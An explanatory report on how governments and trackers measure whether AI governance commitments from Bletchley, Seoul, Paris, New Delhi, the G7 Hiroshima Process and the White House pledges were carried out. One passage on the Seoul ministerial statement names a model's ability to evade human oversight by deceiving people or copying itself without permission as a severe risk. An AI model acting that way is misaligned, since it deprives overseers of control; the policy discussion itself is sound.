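# Tracking whether states carry out their AI governance commitments

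## What states have promised on AI, and what keeping a promise means

Since 2019, governments have adopted international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including sets of principles, summit declarations, a code of conduct for companies and one treaty. Each contains commitments, which are statements by a government that it will do something. Most of the texts are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duty, so no court rules on whether a government did what it said. Databases, reports and indexes called trackers do part of that work instead, by recording what governments or companies did about their commitments.

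One promise to track comes from Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) on 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe unless someone acted to reduce it. They planned this work "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

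Such a promise could turn out in several ways. The governments could publish joint proposals on time. They could hold meetings, publish nothing, and still claim to have collaborated. One country could write a threshold into its own law for reasons unrelated to Seoul, or companies could set thresholds themselves. The subject could also drop off the agenda, and the Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, contains nothing on thresholds. Which of these outcomes counts as keeping the promise depends partly on whose wording one uses. The UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals", which is firmer than stating a plan and an ambition.

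### The main instruments

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes a United Nations advisory body saying there are hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles. The table covers eight that governments agreed among themselves.

| Instrument | Who joined | Legal force | Provision for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 (revised 2023 and 2024) | 42 countries at adoption, 46 governments by July 2021 | Non-binding | Report within five years of the latest revision, then at least every ten years |
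| G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 leaders | Voluntary | Leaders promised to keep both texts under review |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Non-binding | None, beyond a plan to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (Declaration); 27 and the EU (Statement) | Non-binding | None, beyond an intention to report progress on safety science |
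| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | 20 states and the EU had signed by October 2026 | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Each party reports within two years, then periodically |
| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Non-binding | A high-level review |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries by press counts, plus international and private bodies | Non-binding | None; signatories named later events for follow-up |
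| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and international organisations | Non-binding | None |

The non-binding texts differ in how much they ask. The AI Principles of the OECD, a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, are formally a recommendation. The rules printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe such recommendations as "not legally binding" but as a political commitment, and the organisation expects governments that adhere to them to do their best. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "resolve to" cooperate on frontier risks, and the phrase recurs throughout the text. The wording is weaker in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), where the signatories mostly "take note of" charters and platforms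 that they also label voluntary. Before counting commitments, each tracker has to decide whether taking note of something is one.

The 2024 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses different wording, repeatedly stating that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures". That duty begins only after ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty, and the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed one, from the EU. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

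Even the number of signatories needs checking. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) gives 42 at adoption, and *AI Watch*, a tracker from the law firm White & Case, gives 46 governments two years later. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, but the list that Digital Watch published reaches 58 only by naming Estonia twice. The Indian embassy's list for New Delhi has 89 names, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91 after more governments joined. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris statement but later endorsed the New Delhi one, which China and Russia also endorsed.

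### Dated promises, directions and promises about companies

Some commitments specify a product and a deadline. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, instructed their ministers to develop a Comprehensive Policy Framework for AI by the end of that year (G7, 2023). Anyone can check whether the ministers did so by looking for the document. They produced it on time, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has a copy, titled *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. But the promise was easy to keep. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists four pillars of the framework, and one of them, the code of conduct for developers, already existed when the leaders set the deadline. A tracker that counts kept promises gives this one the same weight as a harder one, such as a promise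 to build a laboratory.

Many more commitments give only a general direction. The Seoul ministers wrote that they "aim towards interoperability across AI safety activity", meaning that the testing work of different countries should fit together. They didn't say by when, or how closely the work should fit. If two institutes formed a partnership, a tracker could mark the commitment as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or untestable with about equal justification.

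A third group of promises concerns what companies do. At Bletchley, governments said they "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities in their models. Six months later, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. According to the UK government, they agreed to take input from governments when setting the thresholds at which they would consider risks unmanageable. A government can keep a promise to encourage companies even if no company changes its behavior, and the evidence of whether any did is held mostly by the companies. Natorski argues more broadly that states remain the decisive actors in carrying out soft-law commitments on AI even where companies and civil society take part, which is a reason to keep asking what governments themselves did.

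The Seoul promise on thresholds mixes all of this in a single sentence. It sets a date, but only as an ambition, and relies on the private sector for part of the work.

### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

Implementation, compliance and effectiveness have separate meanings in this field, though everyday speech treats them as near-synonyms. Implementation is the steps a government takes to carry out a commitment, such as issuing a mandate, setting a budget, assigning staff or running a programme. Compliance is how closely a government's actions match its promise, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is whether the commitment changed behaviour or reduced the problem it was meant to address. Policy writing also often refers to the implementation gap, which is the difference between what a government promised and what anyone can show it did.

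Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention shows how implementation, compliance and effectiveness can differ. It requires each party to establish or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance with the convention, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. Suppose a country already has a well-funded, independent human rights authority that can investigate uses of AI. Its government can comply with almost no implementation, by designating that authority in a one-page letter. Suppose instead that the government passes a law, hires fifty people and places the new office under the ministry that runs the country's largest AI systems. It has done a lot of implementation but does not comply, because the office is not independent. Even a government that implements Article 26 and complies with it fully could find it ineffective, with its agencies still using AI some years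 later in the same harmful ways as before.

Something close to the first of these cases has happened. The words "adopt or maintain" allow a party to rely on measures it already has. When the EU ratified in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. It had adopted that law in June 2024, almost three months before the convention opened for signature. This may well amount to compliance, but it is poor evidence that the convention caused anything. A match between a promise and a law is not enough for attribution, which means showing that a government acted because of a commitment and would not have done so anyway.

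### From announcement to effect

Promises that need a new body or programme usually pass through a series of stages, and each leaves a different kind of paper behind.

| Stage | What the government has done | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Stated the commitment in public | The signed text or official statement |
| Given a legal mandate | Assigned the task to a body with authority to do it | A statute, decree, ministerial order or terms of reference |
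| Funded | Set aside money for it | A budget line or appropriation, and later the accounts |
| Staffed | Appointed people to do the work | Appointment notices, staffing figures in an annual report |
| Operating | Begun the work itself | Test reports, inspections, guidance or decisions with dates |
| Having an effect | Changed what others do, or reduced a harm | Before-and-after evidence, with a comparison that rules out other causes |

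The evidence gets harder to find further down the table. A summit host publishes the declaration the same day, but staffing figures may not appear until a year later, in an annex, and showing that a commitment had an effect may require a study that nobody has funded. The steps can also happen out of order, as when a ministry seconds staff to a new unit and starts work while the legislature is still debating the mandate.

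A United Nations promise shows the early part of the sequence. In the Global Digital Compact, part of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), governments committed to start an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024. In Paris the following February, signatories reaffirmed the commitment but did not advance it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reported that the General Assembly then adopted terms of reference for both, with meetings of the Dialogue set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. That took the promise to the stage of a mandate. Finding out whether the panel has money and staff would require checking budget documents and appointments.

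These stages describe what a government has done, not how detailed its rules are. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit published jointly with Microsoft, sorts governance texts into a "stack" with abstract declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. A country can have texts at every level without anyone working to carry them out. A government body's job can also change. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, summarise an expert discussion in which participants gave the example of a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, moving from scanning for future risks towards enforcement. A tracker's entry that was accurate when recorded may therefore be out of date two years later.

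Governments can also reverse a promise at any stage, even a binding one. Under Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention, a party may leave at any time by notifying the Secretary General, which leaves a dated public record, and its departure takes effect a little over three months later. A government that has signed only a declaration doesn't have to notify anyone. It can repeal a law, cut a budget or give an institute a new purpose, and sometimes the only trace is a web page that officials have stopped updating. Trackers that record a government's furthest progress and never check again will overstate what governments have done.

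### Who keeps the record, and for whom

International organisations do some of the tracking themselves. OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's governing council, assessed how governments had carried out the AI Principles in the first five years and concluded that they were implementing them. This favourable conclusion deserves some caution because the OECD was assessing its own principles and, among others, its own members. The OECD also runs OECD.AI, an online observatory with a database of national policies that governments can update. Information supplied this way is self-reported by the government whose conduct is at issue.

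Universities and civil society groups monitor states from outside government. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores whether G7 members keep their summit promises, and the Global Index on Responsible AI compares countries through a network of researchers. Other projects record the texts without assessing whether states acted on them. Digital Policy Alert's *G7* entry for the Paris statement classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", and AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* lists the OECD recommendation as "enacted". Both labels describe the document, so "enacted" does not mean that governments have changed their laws.

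Officials use these records to find policies to copy, companies to learn which rules will apply to them, and campaigners to hold governments to their promises. When a promise is non-binding, publicity is often the only pressure available. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that voluntary frameworks depend on transparency and disclosure.

Records of past promises also bear on whether stronger international agreements are likely. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, argues that AI summits often produce only symbolic declarations and should lead to binding agreements, and that even the Council of Europe convention lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement. The criticism of enforcement is right, since the convention provides for no penalties and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The criticism of reporting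 is somewhat harsh, because the convention sets a two-year deadline for reports, though parties choose the format of their own.

It is less clear how much a good or bad record should change expectations. A government that lets an easy pledge lapse gives little reason to think it would accept foreign inspectors. A kept pledge is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments tend to sign what they already meant to do. States may also take treaties more seriously than communiqués, in which case a poor record on declarations would make a treaty look less promising than it is. The most informative cases are promises that require a government to do something it would rather avoid, such as spending money, quarrelling with its own industry or delaying a product it wanted.

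## What followed the summit pledges of Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Few of the promises governments made at the four AI summits were this uncomfortable to keep. Most concerned meetings, research and reports, and governments kept several of them. The table lists the promises that are specific enough for an outsider to check.

| Summit | Promise | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Meet again in 2024 | Kept, in Seoul in May 2024 |
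| Bletchley | Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Governments formed a network of safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A final scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit | Kept, in January 2025 |
| Seoul | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with the ambition of having proposals before Paris | Not met |
| Paris, February 2025 | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency | Kept, in April 2025 |
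| Paris | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | Hard to judge, since the text has no date and no list of members |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and uses | Hard to judge, since signatories only took note of them |

### The scientific report that began at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration contained few commitments that anyone could verify. Agreements made alongside it produced more concrete results. A minister's statement to the UK Parliament listed two of these, a new UK safety institute and a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, to be led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that countries agreed to support the work and that an interim version came out in May 2024.

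That month the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set an informal deadline for the final report, saying that ministers "look forward to the final publication" before the next summit. The report, by then called the International AI Safety Report, appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. The ministers had also resolved to work together on future such reports, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

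The report is the clearest example of a kept promise in the series, although the promise was among the most weakly worded, since governments said only that they looked forward to a report. The way they organised the work better explains why it was kept. The report had a chair, the UK government provided a secretariat, and the experts could record their disagreements in the text. It makes no policy recommendations, so no government had to accept a conclusion that would bind it. The two editions are good evidence that governments will support shared research on AI risks, but much weaker evidence that they will act on the findings.

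Another agreement at Bletchley went less well. Four developers agreed to testing of their models before release, but Computer Weekly reported that three of them had not given access by April 2024. The agreement was voluntary, so the government testers could not require access. Unlike the scientific report, the testing could delay a company's launch if testers found a problem shortly beforehand.

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

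A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability set in advance. If tests show that a model has reached it, the developer or the government has to respond, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding the model back. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready "for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". Even if they had met that goal, governments could have declined to adopt the proposals.

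The ministers also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, and they began to do so in the statement. One was a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. The statement also lists what an assessment might consider, including a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the larger system around it.

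The ministers named the subject of concern in their statement but set no threshold. Suppose a model helps a chemistry student finish one step in making a nerve agent in half the usual time. The ministers did not specify whether that much help is too much, which test would measure it, or who would have to act on the result. They left those questions for the almost nine months between Seoul and Paris.

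The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in mid-2024, which fits the plan to collaborate with people outside government. But the governments did not bring joint proposals to Paris, and the leaders there did not ask for any. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers other subjects. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities from the statement, including avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work, and making AI environmentally sustainable. Safety appears as one adjective in a series that also includes "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The statement praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but it does not address the thresholds.

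The ministers had promised only a plan and an ambition, so a lenient coder could cite the consultation and record partial implementation. A coder who relied on the firmer UK press release would record a failure. Failure is the more accurate code, because the date was the only part of the promise that could force a result, and it passed without one.

One possible reason, suggested by the contrast with the scientific report, is that the Seoul statement assigned the thresholds to all 27 countries and the EU together, without a lead country, a secretariat or a list of steps. The promise also fell due at a summit with a different host, France, which had the most influence over the agenda and broader aims than the UK had at Bletchley. By February 2025 the United States also had a new administration.

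### Who signed in Paris, and what they promised

The main news from Paris was that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement. Vice President JD Vance used a speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation of AI. The UK government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A tracker that records both countries only as non-signatories would lose the difference between objecting to the direction of the policy and asking for a more precise text.

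Press reports disagree on how many signed. ThePrint adds the European Union and the African Union to the count of 58 countries, which makes 60. Climate Action gives 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, or 63 in all. HCAMag counts 64 signatories, including the Vatican. Counting the two unions differently explains only part of the spread, since the number of countries also varies. Late signatures or errors in the published lists may account for the rest. A tracker would be safest counting the distinct names on the list kept by the Élysée, the French president's office, which hosted the summit, and recording the date of the count. The press totals show only that about sixty governments and international bodies endorsed the text.

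Much of the Paris statement describes work already under way. In the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published, signatories say they have "identified priorities and launched concrete actions". When signatories describe a promise as already launched, there is less to check later, apart from whether the work still exists. One example is the statement's platform for public interest AI, which founding members launched at the summit.

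The most precise date attached to the Paris summit came from the International Energy Agency. Climate Action reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced there that it would launch an observatory on energy, AI and data centres on 10 April 2025, and the agency did so. The summit statement had welcomed the project, so a tracker could reasonably list it as a kept promise, although governments contributed little to it. The statement also affirms a need to improve shared knowledge through a network of observatories on AI and jobs, but it leaves open which countries will take part and by when.

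### New Delhi's wide support

The New Delhi Declaration was endorsed by more governments than the Paris statement, and its endorsers included the United States and China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives a total of 88 countries and international organisations at adoption. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the breakdown at 86 countries and two organisations. Some reports, including Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), shortened this to 88 countries.

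As Bhavsar explains, the declaration has seven pillars, which include wider sharing of AI resources, secure and trusted systems, science, economic growth and training. The full text in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* attaches voluntary projects to these pillars, such as a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy. Anyone can check whether the collection exists and how many entries it has, but a signatory that never contributes breaks no promise, because it undertook only to take note of the collection. The declaration assigns nobody to review progress, so any assessment will have to come from outside the process.

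The summit also produced investment pledges, which are easier to check. Vaishnaw said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments during the event, according to NewsX. Fortune put the boost at $200 billion in its headline and judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Investors' accounts, building permits and finished data centres will eventually show how much of the money arrived. But these pledges were made to India and are separate from the declaration, so they should not count towards the record of the governments that endorsed it.

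The text probably drew such a wide range of endorsers partly because it is soft. Its support for voluntary platforms gives the United States and China little to object to. A duty to fund those platforms or to report each year would have tested how firm the support was, and would probably have reduced the number of endorsers.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a smaller meeting in Paris, which adopted a declaration focused on frontier models, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is easy to confuse with the statement from the 2025 summit, but it covers different matters and has far fewer signatories. Governments and companies signed the same text.

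The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a longer and more specific list of promises than Paris 2025 and New Delhi. In the Dutch government's version, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Policymakers commit to offering confidential channels where whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

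An outsider could check several of these promises, for example by seeing whether a repository is online or whether a government can show where a whistleblower should write. None of the promises has a deadline, so a tracker can record "not yet" indefinitely and never reach "broken". Some are also conditional. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not establish who decides what is appropriate. On serious incidents, the signatories see value in better reporting and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a single meeting about such a mechanism would satisfy.

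The Paris declaration does not include the thresholds from Seoul either. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered it toothless. The common framework could eventually include such limits. The governments in Paris again promised to work on the method, two and a half years after ministers took up the subject in Seoul.

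Government versions of the Paris declaration dated a day apart differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, with a note that the declaration remained open and that updates were continuing. The Dutch government's version of 10 November lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil society groups. Both the French and Dutch texts call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian text omits verification. This omission matters for tracking the promise because verification would let outsiders test the other claims.

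The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, though Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries had called on 21 September for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign that earlier call. The Paris Call then cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same document, as part of the basis for its own commitments. Governments can therefore build on a text they declined to sign, so signature lists are an imperfect guide to what they support.

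### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers issued a statement that left open where to set risk thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit. The framework had to include thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company could choose its own. The companies also agreed to say what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

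AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the commitments under three outcomes: managing the risks, being accountable for managing them, and being open with outsiders about how this is done. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and measures to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission.

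The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors technology companies, compared the frameworks with the pledge when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it gave each of the 16 companies a letter grade based on whether the company had publicly fulfilled every component. According to the ITU's summary, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the ten that had missed at least one component.

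METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from a research group that evaluates AI models, provides a rough check on these numbers. In early 2025 it showed 12 companies with published frameworks, including two, Magic and Nvidia, that were not among the original 16 signatories. Ten of the original signatories had therefore published something, though xAI labelled its document a draft, and six had not. This matches the tracker's split, which had six companies in full compliance and four in partial compliance.

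The tracker's grades are much less favourable than its count of compliant companies. The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete in every company's framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could be fully compliant and still receive a poor grade, because compliance required only that each component be present, while the grade also reflected the quality of the written policy and, where there was evidence, how the company had carried it out. The grades involve more judgement than the count, and a reader who disagrees with the Midas Project about what makes a good threshold could reasonably give different ones.

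Both results describe February 2025. Companies have revised their frameworks since then, so the count should not be used to describe their current policies. The ITU was still using the February figures in its report later that year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. A tracker that counted them would judge companies that had less than a week to comply alongside others that had almost nine months.

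### Why publishing is easier to score than following

A published framework is a dated document that anyone can compare with a checklist, but most of the evidence that a company follows it is internal, in test results, security logs and minutes of decisions about releases. Suppose a company promises to stop deployment if a model could seriously help someone make biological weapons, and then releases a model without comment. Outsiders can't tell whether tests showed that the model was safely below the limit, the tests were weak, or the company ignored a worrying result.

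The promise to stop is particularly hard to test because it applies only when a model crosses a threshold and no safeguard is good enough. A company that has never faced that situation has not broken the promise, but has not shown that it would keep it. The company can also rewrite its threshold before a model reaches it, and the change could go unnoticed unless someone outside the company keeps the old versions and compares them.

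Conditions in the frameworks add to the difficulty. In its early 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under Google's framework from the same period, whether the company adopted its protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A company could skip an expensive safeguard and argue that it had followed its framework exactly. These conditions may be sensible, since a single developer that holds back does little good if its rivals release equivalent models. But they make the commitment much weaker than the existence of a published framework suggests.

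Before the deadline, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the pledge as more substantial than most possible alternatives. But it complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans and paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them. Counting published frameworks can reinforce that habit, though it is still useful for identifying companies that have not published one.

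### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The most detailed public scoring of company pledges covers an earlier set, which the White House obtained in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses 16 companies on eight commitments. These cover testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, reporting of flaws by outsiders, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI for major social problems. Nine of these companies were also among the 16 at Seoul.

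Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledges. The commitment on social risks, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then gathered what each company had published by 31 December 2024, using manual searches and an AI search tool that suggested further documents. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators for which they found sufficient evidence.

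The 16 companies scored 53% on average, or 52% in the journal's published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These results only partly match the Seoul tracker. All six forum members had published safety frameworks by early 2025, according to METR's list. Among the lower scorers, IBM scored 53% against the White House commitments and Cohere 43%, but Cohere had published a Seoul framework and IBM had not. The two measures differ because the White House pledges cover a broad range of activity, including education and research on social problems, while the Seoul pledge centres on one document about severe risks.

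Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. This commitment had three indicators, for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none met all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two each. (The body of the paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports imply 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

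The 17% score for security is best read as a measure of what companies had publicly shown, which sets a lower bound on what they had done. Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had released themselves, and recorded a zero whenever these contained too little evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. They also have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other area, because a detailed account of their defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company satisfied each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

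Some low scores also reflect how the White House drafted the pledges. It made similar demands of companies in different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models and have few weights of their own to protect. This also raised some scores. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned the points because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

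The scoring was generous in other places. Every company received credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its work with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A stricter rule would have required the researchers to weigh a company's whole record on children, and the pledge gives no guidance on how to do that.

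The scores cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had over 15 months before scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, high scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first.

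They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show completion, address the companies they suit, and require public reports, for example six months after signing. The reports should also state what each company did differently because of the pledge. The White House has since added another voluntary pledge, the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which came too late to be included in these scores.

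## The Hiroshima Process and its company reports

Companies already file regular public reports on the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the reporting system and had published 60 reports by 30 November 2026, but it does not check whether they are true.

### What the G7 promised and what it left to companies

G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. The framework that their ministers completed that December has four elements, which Socol de la Osa lists in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*: an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects. The principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code gives more detailed guidance to developers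 and sets out 11 actions. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from two American research organisations, mention identifying and reducing risks, public reporting, authenticating AI-generated content and developing technical standards. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

All 11 actions fall to companies and other organisations. The voluntary code only encourages them to act, and some of its wording is softer still. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) quotes a passage under which organisations "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" on safety, fairness and related subjects. Governments kept the much smaller job of publishing the texts, cooperating on projects and finding a way to monitor the code. It makes sense to judge the monitoring system separately from the companies that report to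 it.

### Building the monitoring system

The G7 committed to a monitoring mechanism in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. The G7's digital and technology working group then asked the OECD to design one. The request covered only "organisations choosing to implement" the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). A task force of 17 organisations advised on the design. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the members.

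The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, and G7 members received the results on 18 September. Ministers had resolved to complete the framework by the end of 2024, and it opened to companies on 7 February 2025. The governments did what they had promised, though a strict coder might count it as a few weeks late.

At the launch, 13 companies committed to taking part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 had published a report by the end of October 2025, although Amazon's came out more than six months after the first deadline of 15 April.

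The questionnaire they completed has 39 questions in seven sections, each corresponding to numbered actions in the code. The sections cover risk evaluation, security, transparency, internal governance, marking of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Nearly all the questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance, under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate. In return, it may appear under the "HAIP Brand", a listing that the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

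The OECD can remove an organisation from that listing if its answers turn out to be false or it acts inconsistently with them. But OECD staff don't look for falsehoods, so removal depends on someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, finding one.

### Who has reported

The table gives the organisations on the OECD list at the end of November 2026, sorted by the country under which they filed.

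| Country | 2025 (25 reports) | 2026, to 30 November (35 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SUHUL |
| France | None | Artefact, EuroAIGuard, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
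| Canada | TELUS, TELUS Digital | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| Germany | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai | Data Privacy and AI |
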